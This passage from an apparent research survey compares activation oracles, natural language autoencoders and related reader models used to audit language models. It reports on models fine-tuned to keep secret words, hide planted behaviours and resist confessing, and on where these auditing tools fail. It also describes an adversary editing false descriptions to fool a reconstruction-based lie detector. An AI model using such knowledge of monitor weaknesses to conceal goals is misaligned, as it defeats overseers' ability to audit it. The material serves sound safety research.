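*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). ADL averages δ over 10,000 texts at each of the first five token positions. It converts the averages into tokens with Patchscopes and the logit lens, and also adds them to the suspect model's activations to see how its writing changes. GPT-5 reads the results, prompts both models a few times if its budget allows, and writes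 a hypothesis about the training. Another language model grades the hypothesis from 1 to 5.

Karvonen and colleagues replaced ADL with an oracle. They trained six models, versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B that gave bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The models were given a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and the oracle received δ for the first ten tokens with the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" The oracle had never been trained on differences between activations. It needed no tuning, whereas ADL uses about 100 trial outputs to set its steering strength. Both methods averaged about 2 out of 5, slightly better than an auditor who could only talk to the models.

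This tie doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Under the rubric, a 2 means the auditor roughly identified the topic of the training, and a higher score requires noticing that something is wrong with the model. But half of the training data was ordinary chat, and only one of the six models misbehaved noticeably on unrelated questions, so Karvonen and colleagues think 2 may have been close to the highest possible score.

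Blasi Núñez and colleagues later ran the same kind of test, including an NLA, on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, where higher scores were clearly possible. The auditor without access to activations could send five prompts to both models, while the other auditors couldn't send any.

| Training data | ADL | Oracle | NLA | Conversation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
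| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

With only three models, the order of the first three methods is uncertain, but all three scored higher than conversation on every model. The NLA's low scores seem to come partly from its style. Its descriptions usually open with a genre and format, as in "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". The genre label recurs in nearly every description, while finance appears in only some, so the auditor mistook the label for the main finding.

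It isn't obvious that an NLA should be able to read δ at all, since it trains only on whole activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first checked this with analogies. For "Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq", the vector would be

h(Greece) + h(Baghdad) − h(Athens)

At the best token position, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the missing fourth word, depending on the model, and almost none named the subtracted word. Word association alone doesn't explain this, because in cases where descriptions of the third word alone never mentioned the fourth, descriptions of the combined vector still named it 77% to 82% of the time.

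They then tested four models, with 20 versions of each trained to keep a word secret. The prompts were unrelated to guessing games, and the NLA described δ four times at each token. For most versions, the secret word appeared in at least one description. However, "book" and "song" appeared for nearly every version, whatever its secret was. An auditor who saw "book" in the descriptions of a single suspect model couldn't tell that it also appeared for most of the others. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend comparing the descriptions with those of other fine-tuned models before drawing conclusions.

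Further training on differences helped in some cases. The reward was the usual reconstruction reward plus a bonus when a description contained the correct word. After training with six secret words, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B named the correct word in 35.8% of descriptions for seven new secret words, up from 9.2%. It rarely named the wrong secret word, so it hadn't simply learned to list nouns. The NLA for Gemma 3 12B improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The Qwen NLA also mentioned hints or secrecy less often, by 9 percentage points on average. For an auditor who doesn't yet know that there is a secret, that loss could outweigh the improvement in naming the word.

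An auditor can't reuse an NLA on every model produced by further training of the original. Reconstruction remained good for most of the lightly trained versions, but for versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to keep a secret, FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret. The original NLA was useless for Qwen2.5-Coder, which had much more extra training.

### An oracle that stopped reporting the secret

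Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on the original model and then used it on the secret-keeping versions. Bersia and Gaintseva found that training the oracle on the secret-keeping model can make it worse at uncovering the secret, even though the oracle is then trained on the same model's activations that it will have to read.

They worked with five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book) and trained an oracle on each secret-keeping version of Qwen3-8B. The results below are for versions that give hints and were trained only on the guessing game.

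| Model on which the oracle trained | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A version with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| The version under test | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was therefore bad at finding "leaf" but could often find "moon". When the researchers trained a target to hide both words, the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", while the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

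The likely reason is that a trace of the secret word was present throughout the oracle's training, while the answers it had to learn had nothing to do with the word. The oracle could have learned to ignore it. The oracle's activations still contained the information, since a linear probe on them could identify which of the five words the target was hiding. When the researchers removed the weight changes from training in layers 18 to 23, the oracle again gave the secret word a higher probability.

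The effect was smaller for targets trained to refuse questions about the secret, and every oracle did worse on those targets. The experiment also covers only one base model and five words. Still, it gives a reason to train oracles on a model from before the suspicious training, if one is available.

An NLA could in principle have a similar blind spot. If something is the same in every activation, the AR can learn to reproduce it without using the description. This doesn't seem to have happened in the Haiku 3.5 audit, where the NLA started from the suspect model and its descriptions generally mentioned reward-model bias more often as training progressed.

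### Traces left by narrow training

The success of ADL raises a doubt about most of these experiments. Minder and colleagues applied it to 33 models with narrow training, reading their activations on unrelated web text. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, and ADL returned tokens that included "cat" and "kitty". An auditor with ADL and five prompts identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. The best auditor without ADL, which had 50 prompts, did so for 39%.

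Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfit. If every training example shares a theme, a model can lower its loss by representing that theme whatever text it is given. To test this, they replaced the part of each fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the same part of the original model's activations. The models became worse at predicting their own training data, as expected, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text.

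Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no traces. A hidden goal in a production model would probably come from long and varied training, so its traces might be much fainter than those of a secret that researchers planted with a few hundred similar conversations. A reader model that finds the planted secret can put such information into words when the signal is strong, but its success rate can't be carried over to production models.

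Researchers can weaken the traces by mixing unrelated text into the training data. When Minder and colleagues mixed the two in equal amounts, no auditor averaged more than 2 out of 5, although some of the models also learned their false facts less well. In an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained their models without any unrelated chat, and white-box methods looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They then retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated data as secret-keeping data.

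Karvonen and colleagues used diluted training data for the secret word, the user's gender and the bad advice, so the objection applies less to those results. It seems to apply more to the NLA results on secret words. In those, the word was easiest to find at tokens before the user's prompt, where δ is the same whatever the user asks. A constant trace would also appear at those tokens.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much the training method matters. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. Further training, in a weaker or stronger form, taught them not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses after each investigation.

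With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Oracles were one of the two best white-box tools and improved on conversation for 8 of the 14 behaviours. The gains from white-box tools depended on how the model was trained. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations, and against the stronger training they often made the auditor less successful. The Haiku 3.5 model with the hidden motive also learned about reward-model biases from synthetic documents, so it may have been a relatively easy target.

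The best tool in *AuditBench* was black-box. A second language model wrote varied openings, the target continued each as plain text, and the auditor read the results. This raised the success rate to 58.0%.

The auditor may be partly responsible for the low scores of white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested separately but didn't help the auditor, which used them too little, couldn't distinguish useful evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. The oracle tool gave five answers at every token of 50 prompts, so a correct answer could easily have been one among thousands.

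## Tests of whether the answer comes from the activation

Suppose a target model processes a text about Japan, and a reader model given its activation names the yen as the country's currency. The target may have computed that answer, and the reader may have decoded it from the activation. The reader may instead have recovered only "Japan" by text inversion and supplied the currency itself, or produced the answer from the question alone. To distinguish these cases, researchers change one possible source of the answer, keep the others fixed and check whether the answer changes.

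### Answering from the text

The simplest control replaces the activation with the text that produced it. Li and colleagues tried this on the six kinds of fact Pan and colleagues had used to test LatentQA. A Llama 3.1 8B with no LatentQA training received the target model's input followed by the question.

They also checked whether the activations contain enough of the text for a reader to reconstruct it and answer the questions that way. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a text from its layer-15 activations. This copy reconstructed the test inputs, and an ordinary Llama answered the questions from the reconstructions.

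| Question about | LatentQA decoder, from activations | Ordinary Llama, from the text | Ordinary Llama, from reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| A food's country | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| An athlete's position | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| An athlete's sport | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| A product's company | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| A star's constellation | 41% | 43% | 42% |
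| Average | 64% | 64% | 64% |

With another model, Ministral 8B, the text-only version did better than the decoder, averaging 68% against 61%. The decoder's advantage on athletes may come partly from the scoring, which counted only the first 20 tokens of an answer. An ordinary chat model tends to use more tokens before giving the answer.

These results show that the decoder could reach the same scores by recovering the input text from the activation, though they don't prove that it does. A high score on these questions is therefore not evidence that the decoder reads anything the target model computed from that text.

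Text is harder to reconstruct from a single activation, but the reconstruction often contains enough to answer the questions. An ordinary Llama given reconstructions from one activation averaged about 30% on the same questions. Patchscopes averaged 38%, but it made one attempt for each layer of the reader and was scored as correct if any attempt was right. With a single attempt, it averaged about 10%.

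NLAs have a similar problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their main tests, so they use the tests only to compare NLAs with each other. They also found that descriptions sometimes quote the source word for word. A description has fewer than 500 tokens, too few to reproduce the longer training texts in full, but a reader rarely needs the whole input. For example, the word "Japan" is enough to answer a question about the yen.

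### Facts that only the target has learned

A better test uses questions whose answers are in neither the text nor the decoder's knowledge. Li and colleagues created PersonaQA for this purpose. It is a set of invented people who each have a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They trained the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them. The decoder then had to answer questions about each person from the target's activations on a prompt that named the person but didn't give the answers.

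| Version of PersonaQA | How the facts relate to the names | LatentQA decoder, average | Text-only model, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | They fit the background that the name suggests | 33% | 15% |
| Shuffled | The researchers reassigned them, so the name gives no clue | 3.5% | 1% |
| Fantasy | Both the names and the facts are made up | 0% | 0% |

The decoder named the right country 72% of the time on the original version, but its results on the other two versions undercut this apparent success. On the shuffled version, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled facts the target had learned. The decoder seems to have recovered the name and predicted from it what a person with that name would like.

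The score of zero on the fantasy version is less informative, because the decoder would have had to spell out a word it had never seen. That would be hard even if the activation contained some trace of the word.

To give the decoder the missing facts, the researchers made a larger fantasy set, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per question, and trained both the decoder and the target on it. The decoder's accuracy rose to about 24%, similar to that of a linear probe on the target's activations. But a decoder trained on the fantasy facts still scored about 27% when it read activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. If it had used only what the target had learned, it should have scored close to zero, apart from lucky guesses. The target's prompt contained the names, and the decoder evidently drew the rest from its own weights.

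Karvonen and colleagues got better results with activation oracles. The original dataset was not public, so they built their own version with 100 people and shuffled facts, then generated 500 biographies and interviews about each person. The target model received only "My name is" followed by the person's name. The oracle had trained on a version of the target model that had not yet learned about these people, so the oracle could not have learned the answers in its own training.

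On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained reader to about 14% with the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. Neither the text nor the oracle's memory contains the facts, so this is fairly good evidence that some of the answers came from the activations. Part of the improvement could still be better guessing, because there are few popular sports and board games to choose from. Running the oracle on the original model's activations for the same names would show how much of the improvement is guessing.

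It is also unclear how high a score is possible. The fine-tuned targets answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but scored close to chance when the same questions were rephrased as yes or no. Karvonen and colleagues think this suggests that the knowledge is brittle and may not be firmly encoded in the activations. Retrieving Maria's favourite board game would also be of little use to a model reading "My name is Maria Silva". The researchers couldn't use a linear probe to check whether the activations encoded the answers, because often only three to five people shared an answer.

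PersonaQA is useful because it separates the target's knowledge from the reader's. It doesn't test for privileged information in the strict sense, because an auditor could learn most of the facts by asking the target.

### One text, three secrets

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a clean version of this control on NLAs. They fine-tuned three versions of each of four open models, each version to keep a different word secret ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They then gave all three versions the same prompts, none of which contained any of the words, and had the same NLA, trained only on the original model, describe the activations at every prompt token.

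For each of the three versions of the target, the NLA's descriptions named that version's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Only the target's weights varied, so the difference can't come from the NLA just recovering the text or from the reader's general knowledge.

The experiment covers only three words, and the NLA may have read a constant trace of the narrow fine-tuning rather than a word the target was using at the time. Bersia and Gaintseva found that linear probes could identify the word a model was hiding even while the model answered unrelated requests. They point out that the probes may have learned to recognise each fine-tuned model instead of the concept, because activations from the same models appeared in both the training and test data.

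Their comparison of oracles, described earlier, keeps the target fixed and changes the oracle. An oracle trained on the secret-keeping model named that model's word much less often than one trained on the original model. An answer can therefore come from the activation and still depend heavily on the oracle's training.

### The same words after a different problem

Secret-word models differ in their weights, but an auditor more often wants to know what a single model has worked out in a particular context. Oracles have done worse at this. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tested the released oracles for Qwen3 on several tasks where recovering nearby text should not help.

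In one test, the target worked on 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and a version that lacked something necessary. For example, one version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, while the other gave only its floor area. The experimenters looked for neutral phrases that appeared in the target's reasoning about both versions, such as "That means we only need to". They gave the oracle the activations from these phrases and asked it about missing information.

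The words were identical, so any difference in the oracle's answers would have to come from the context in the activations. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing, and it never correctly identified what was missing.

This is good evidence that the oracle's answers followed the words, but weaker evidence that the oracle missed information in the activations. The target may not have detected the gap, or may not have represented it at such an unremarkable phrase. A linear probe that detected the gap from the same activations would rule out both possibilities.

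An arithmetic test gave a similar result. The target had to answer without writing any reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the number from the activations before the answer. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8369. Chalnev's NLA-like system also repeated a few numbers, even when a linear probe could read the first digit of the answer, so at least part of that failure came from the system rather than from missing information in the activations.

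Jakkli and colleagues also tested the oracles on sycophancy. They chose questions on which Qwen3-32B reliably changed its answer from A to B when the user expressed a preference, and then justified B without mentioning the user. The oracle read the activations from the whole reply and had to distinguish 10 such replies from 10 given without the user's preference. Its AUC was 0.60, slightly better than guessing. A linear probe did better, but they scored it on its training data. With only 20 replies, neither result is precise.

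### Why the model changed its mind

Oracles had more success explaining why a reasoning model was about to backtrack (abandon its current line of reasoning). Jakkli and colleagues collected about 2,300 such moments and chose ones where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. The researchers removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, which left about 5%.

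To see what those answers depended on, the experimenters edited the target's earlier reasoning so that it would backtrack for a different reason, but kept the wording at the point of backtracking. In one problem, the target had used the difference of two squares to confirm that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. In both versions, the oracle read activations only from the words ". Wait,".

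The oracle's answer correctly changed from algebraic identities to checking digits, but the phrase "units digit" appeared immediately before the words it was reading. Across the 15 edited problems, every correct update repeated a keyword from just before those words. The oracle had obtained information from outside the words it was reading, so the activations did matter, but that information was mostly nearby text that an auditor could have read directly.

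This experiment was hard to run on a larger scale because many edits stopped the target from backtracking or made it backtrack for an unrelated reason.

### Censored topics

The experimenters encountered a different problem when they used the oracles to study censorship. Qwen3 models contain information about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but they often give false answers about them or refuse to discuss them. An oracle given the activations that produced a refusal might reveal the information the model left out.

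The oracle produced the censored information, but it was a copy of Qwen and had learned the same facts in pretraining. When the experimenters removed the activations and asked the same questions, it sometimes revealed more than it had with them. An ordinary copy of Qwen given only the transcript did about as well on most of the prompts. The oracle's training seems to have weakened its censorship, so its answers are little evidence of what the target represented while refusing.

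Jakkli and colleagues recommend always repeating a test without activations. If the answers stay just as good, the activations weren't needed. This control can't rule out text inversion, because removing the activation also removes the text that the reader might recover from it. To rule that out, researchers also need a text-only comparison.

### How fair the tests were

*Building Better Activation Oracles* argues that some of these tests underestimated the oracles. Bauer and colleagues largely attribute the near-chance sycophancy results to the Qwen oracles' habit of answering "No". On the paper's own sycophancy task, this habit hid an AUC of 0.83.

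That explanation may not be enough. The earlier experimenters also reported an AUC, which a misplaced threshold shouldn't affect if they calculated it from the oracle's probabilities. The two teams used different tests, and differences in either the models or the examples could explain the gap between 0.60 and 0.83. The tendency to answer "No" also doesn't fit the swimming-pool test well, since the oracle often answered that information was missing when it wasn't. The oracle's probabilities may still have differed between the two versions even though its answers didn't.

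The other objection is that the oracles received too few activations. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack. With activations from about 20 tokens, the oracle did as well as Qwen3-8B did when reading the full text, and with 50 it did better. The text-only comparison makes this result useful, but the model reading the text was an ordinary one, while the oracle had trained on a million examples of answering questions.

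A fairer comparison would be with a model that had the same training but received the text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this early in their project and found that it performed about as well as the oracle. They mention the result only in a footnote and say they are too uncertain to present it as strong evidence. If the finding held up, oracles would have no advantage for monitoring a model whose transcript is available, but they would still be useful for learning what a particular activation contains or for auditing a model with different weights.

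Their benchmark also includes a test like the swimming-pool one, with identical words from different contexts. The improved oracles gave different answers for different contexts considerably more often than the originals did, so better training seems to help with this weakness.

### Signals that the text did not show

The oracles that failed the tests above passed some others. Jakkli and colleagues steered the target with a vector for pirates, weakly enough that its writing hardly changed. At that strength, the oracle detected the steering, but a language model reading the output did not. This rules out text inversion, because the text contained nothing about pirates to recover. The task is still easier than most audits, because the experimenters had themselves added the concept to the activations.

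In another test, the oracle chose among four possible reasons for backtracking and was right 66% of the time. A language model that was given only the words at that point scored 47%. The test had 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) note that with Patchscopes, familiar word associations can override what the activation contains. Their method, Concept Lens, therefore separates suggesting a phrase from checking it. The model first proposes candidate phrases, using the prompt and clues from a token-level lens. It then reads each candidate in a fixed, unrelated passage to produce a vector for that phrase. The method ranks the candidates by how closely their vectors match the original activation, regardless of how likely the model was to propose them.

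In one example, a prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model has to identify the object as a black hole before it can answer "event horizon", and Concept Lens ranks "black hole" highest. Across 2,400 such prompts and five models, the intermediate concept reached the top ten 37% or 55% of the time, depending on which token-level lens supplied the clues. Most failures occurred because the list of candidate phrases didn't include the right one. When the researchers added it, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts.

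They also tested two nearly identical logic puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both. Concept Lens found the concept of a contradiction between the statements for the contradictory puzzle, and the concept of the youngest person for the other. A careful person could find the contradiction by reading the puzzle, so the information was in the input. But the result suggests that a model's activations can represent a problem that its answer leaves out. This makes it somewhat more likely that the oracle itself was at fault when it failed on the swimming-pool problems.

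### Descriptions that help more than the text

Most of the comparisons so far test whether a reader given activations can match a model given text. Bazzani and Mossing found a case where NLA descriptions did better. They chose three facts about an author that might help a language model predict the next word but that a chatbot probably never learned to report.

| Fact about the author | Source texts | Possible answers |
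|---|---|---|
| Age | 901 blog posts | Three age groups |
| Historical period | 996 excerpts from books | Three periods between 1700 and 1920 |
| Native language | 849 essays in English | Nine languages |

One test excluded texts that stated or directly implied the answer. Qwen3-8B had to identify each fact, once from the text and once from NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random positions. For almost all of the 32 question wordings tested, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

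Bazzani and Mossing call this latent knowledge, meaning that Qwen's activations contain information that Qwen can't or won't report when asked. This reading is reasonable, and neither a good memory nor text inversion alone would obviously provide this advantage over the text. However, the information isn't found only in the activations. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model could skip the NLA.

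The training of the NLA's activation verbalizer is another possible explanation. The verbalizer is a copy of Qwen that first learned to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.6's notes on what matters in a text. It might have learned to recognise an eighteenth-century style or a Korean speaker's English from whatever it recovers, and to mention it when ordinary Qwen would not. Qwen also had the benefit of eight descriptions for each position. A copy of Qwen trained to write the same notes from the text would be a better comparison than ordinary Qwen.

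Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an NLA adds less of its own reasoning than a model answering questions about a transcript. A model with the full transcript can combine clues that the target never combined, while an activation verbalizer has only one activation to work from. This argument seems plausible for clues scattered over a long conversation. It is less reassuring when a single activation contains a name or a country, because PersonaQA showed how much a reader can add to a name.

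### Whether a model reads itself best

Most reader models start as copies of their targets, so it matters whether a copy has an advantage over a different model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B. The training examples were directions from a sparse autoencoder, paired with existing labels. Models whose activations differed in size from the target's also needed a linear map to convert the target's vectors into their own format.

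The researchers scored descriptions of new features by how similar they were to the existing labels. Whole activations have no labels, so they scored those descriptions by how well another model could use them to predict the real values, much as OpenAI had scored its neuron labels. The table gives the correlations, multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | New features, similarity to labels | Whole activations, correlation |
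|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, a copy of the target | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a map fitted in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a map that starts out random | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The copy did much better than the larger Llama and Qwen, especially on whole activations, which were not in the training data. It also needed fewer examples, reaching 71% to 89% of its final scores with 0.8% of the training features, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen.

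This advantage seems to come mostly from having activations in a similar format, as Li, Guo and colleagues partly conclude, although they describe it as privileged access to the model's own internals. Llama 3 8B, an earlier relative, did as well as the copy, and fitting the map in advance nearly tripled the 70B model's score on whole activations. This suggests that an auditor could use a reader on a close relative of the model the reader came from. Reading works poorly between unrelated models. When Ministral learned to read Llama's activations with LatentQA, it scored between 0% and 20% on the questions about countries, athletes and so on.

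Two further experiments tested whether a model can predict the effects of interventions on itself. In the first, the researchers replaced some of Qwen3-8B's activations on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" with those from the same prompt about Rome. The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. In the second, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer had to predict what would happen without it. After training, a copy of Qwen was exactly right 64% of the time in the first experiment and 83% in the second, compared with 54% and 58% for Llama 3.1 8B. Without training, Qwen's figures were 5% and 9%.

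A compatible format can't explain the second result, because the explainer read only text. A copy of Qwen probably predicts Qwen well because the same questions tend to be hard for both models and the same hints tend to sway both, so the copy's own knowledge is a good guide to the target's. But this similarity makes it harder to tell where an answer came from, since a correct answer from the reader's weights can look the same as one from the activation. The similarity also stops helping once fine-tuning gives the target something the reader lacks, which is often what an auditor is looking for.

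*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found a similar advantage in ordinary written explanations. Models explained their own answers, and the experimenters measured how much each explanation helped another model predict the first model's behaviour. They then replaced these with explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more helpful in every family tested, even when the unrelated model was stronger. The advantage could come partly from access to the model's written reasoning, but it also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning before answering.

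*Understanding AI from the Inside*, however, cites a finding that models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their word choices are) than at predicting other models'. Apparent introspection may therefore be general reasoning about how language models behave.

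## How often the outputs are false, vague or overconfident

An answer can be based on the activation and still be wrong. To measure how often this happens, researchers split a reader model's output into claims and check each one, usually against the text that the target model was processing.

### Themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on text resembling pretraining data. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the claims in the NLA's output that the text could confirm or refute, judged each one and recorded how specific it was. For a text about Korean historical records, the claims included a theme (records of the Joseon dynasty), a name (the historical figure Jungjong) and supposed quotations. The NLA also incorrectly wrote that the text mentions the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, the dynasty's official annals.

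That error is typical. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of this NLA's claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of its claims about people and other entities and 24% of its claims about details. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. The gap is probably due in part to themes being easier to get right, since "formal historical writing" fits far more texts than "Jungjong" does.

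Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had the NLA describe the last 10 tokens of each text, and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. The AV samples each description separately, so an invented name will often change from one token to the next, while information the target model keeps representing should recur.

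Checking whether a claim recurs is useful to an auditor who reads many descriptions. Suppose 1% of an NLA's descriptions contain the same false, alarming claim, such as that the model is hiding something. If the errors were independent, an auditor reading 100 descriptions would have a 63% chance of finding the claim at least once, but only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of finding it at three or more of any given ten tokens. Real errors aren't independent, because neighbouring activations have a lot in common and the same AV reads all of them, so a consistent misreading can recur too. Themes also probably recur more than details do, so repetition may partly just pick out themes, which were already more reliable.

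### Checking a claim by changing it

As described earlier, deleting true claims harms the AR's reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the effect was noisy for individual texts. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tried a stricter version. Instead of deleting a claim, Dingeto changed it to a false alternative, left the rest of the description alone and measured how far the reconstruction score fell. The score is

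r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and the wrong activations. A score of 0 is therefore no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 for reconstruction. When Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. This is a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. In a related control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Allowing for misses at that rate would raise the figure to about 8%, so the reconstruction still wouldn't depend on most of the specific claims.

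The results of deleting claims and of changing them are compatible. Deleting "King Jungjong" from a description also removes the clues that the text concerns Korea and royalty, while replacing it with another Joseon king's name keeps them. The AR is therefore of little use to an auditor who wants to know which king the text mentions.

Dingeto also found that linear probes on the same activations recovered specific facts only about 6% of the time after correcting for chance, compared with about 18% for the general subject. This suggests that AVs may confabulate partly because the activation at a single token contains few of the details, so an AV that has learned to write names and quotations has to make them up.

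An adversary could also fool a lie detector based on the reconstruction score. When an adversary edited false descriptions to raise their scores, the edits removed about 87% of the score penalty for lying. Dingeto's alternative, RECAP, trains the target model so that simple probes can read chosen content from its activations. In a small model, Pythia-160M, a probe separated the edited lies from true claims with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 without RECAP. But RECAP can't check claims that nobody anticipated, because developers would have to choose the content in advance and retrain the target.

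### Mostly unsupported, but still useful

Lek and colleagues measured the accuracy of descriptions separately from their usefulness. They used one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three judges. The utility judge read only the description and answered multiple-choice questions about the source text or the target model's reply. The source-support judge read both the description and the source text. It split the description into claims and marked each as supported, contradicted or unsupported, quoting the text as evidence for the first two verdicts. The writing judge read only the description and looked for unclear, inconsistent or repetitive passages.

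They tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description those claims take up | Accuracy on 12 classification tasks | Accuracy at picking the real continuation from ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
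| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

A description can be mostly false and still support correct answers. In one example, the source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The judge counted these invented names as contradicted by the text, but a reader who had only the description could tell that the text reveals somebody's real name.

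A classification question may need only one correct clue from the description, while the error rate counts every claim. A description that states the topic correctly and invents nine details would have an error rate of 90%, but could still be enough to answer a question about the topic. The invented details may even help, since they tend to come from the right subject. The error rate is also strict, because a sensible guess counts as an error if the source text neither states nor implies it.

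Lek and colleagues then made the questions harder by pairing similar texts that have different answers. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book. Late in training, reading the right description raised the log probability of the correct answer by 0.31 to 0.49 on average. A judge that initially gave the correct answer a probability of 50% would then give it between 68% and 82%. The descriptions therefore contain some specific information, but often not enough to settle such a question.

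### Whether training makes it worse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the error rate stayed about the same during reinforcement learning, Lek and colleagues found that it rose, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports the sharpest rise.

| Target models | Measure | Change during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | False claims about the text | Roughly flat |
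| Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus v1.5 8B | Claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support | Up by at most 11 percentage points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with a fifth of the usual documents | Average truth score, with partial credit | Down from 21% to 7.6% |

The result from Lek and colleagues can look more dramatic than it is. They report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and a "confabulation index", but the index combines two measures:

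I = ½ (R/R<sub>0</sub> + D/D<sub>0</sub>)

R is the share of bad claims, D is the number of writing defects per description, and R<sub>0</sub> and D<sub>0</sub> are their values after the warm start. Suppose bad claims rise from 70% to 80% and defects from 0.7 to 1.5 per description, which are roughly the changes Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found. The index then rises from 1 to 1.64. Only 0.07 of that increase comes from the claims, and the rest comes from worse writing, which they also observed.

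Some disagreement remains, because bad claims did become more common in the open models. The Claude models may behave differently, or training may change the mix of claims. If half of an NLA's claims were about themes and half were about details, and each kind were as accurate as in the Opus 4.6 NLA, 44% of the claims would be true. If training then reduced themes to a fifth of the claims, only 32% would be true, even though neither kind had become less reliable. Early in training, the descriptions became better at separating similar texts, which fits a shift towards detail. Tracking themes and details separately during training would test this explanation.

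### Rewarding accurate claims

When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accurate claims in the last 50 iterations of training, Claude Opus 4.8 acted as the judge. It received the source text, four sampled continuations of up to 40 tokens each, and a shuffled group of descriptions. It scored each description from 1 to 9, and the reward became

r = −‖h − ĥ‖² + β(s − 5)/4

where s is the judge's score. They set β to 0.0213, which made the judge responsible for roughly half of the variation in the reward. Specific, correct claims earned the most, false claims cost a lot, and empty generalities earned almost nothing.

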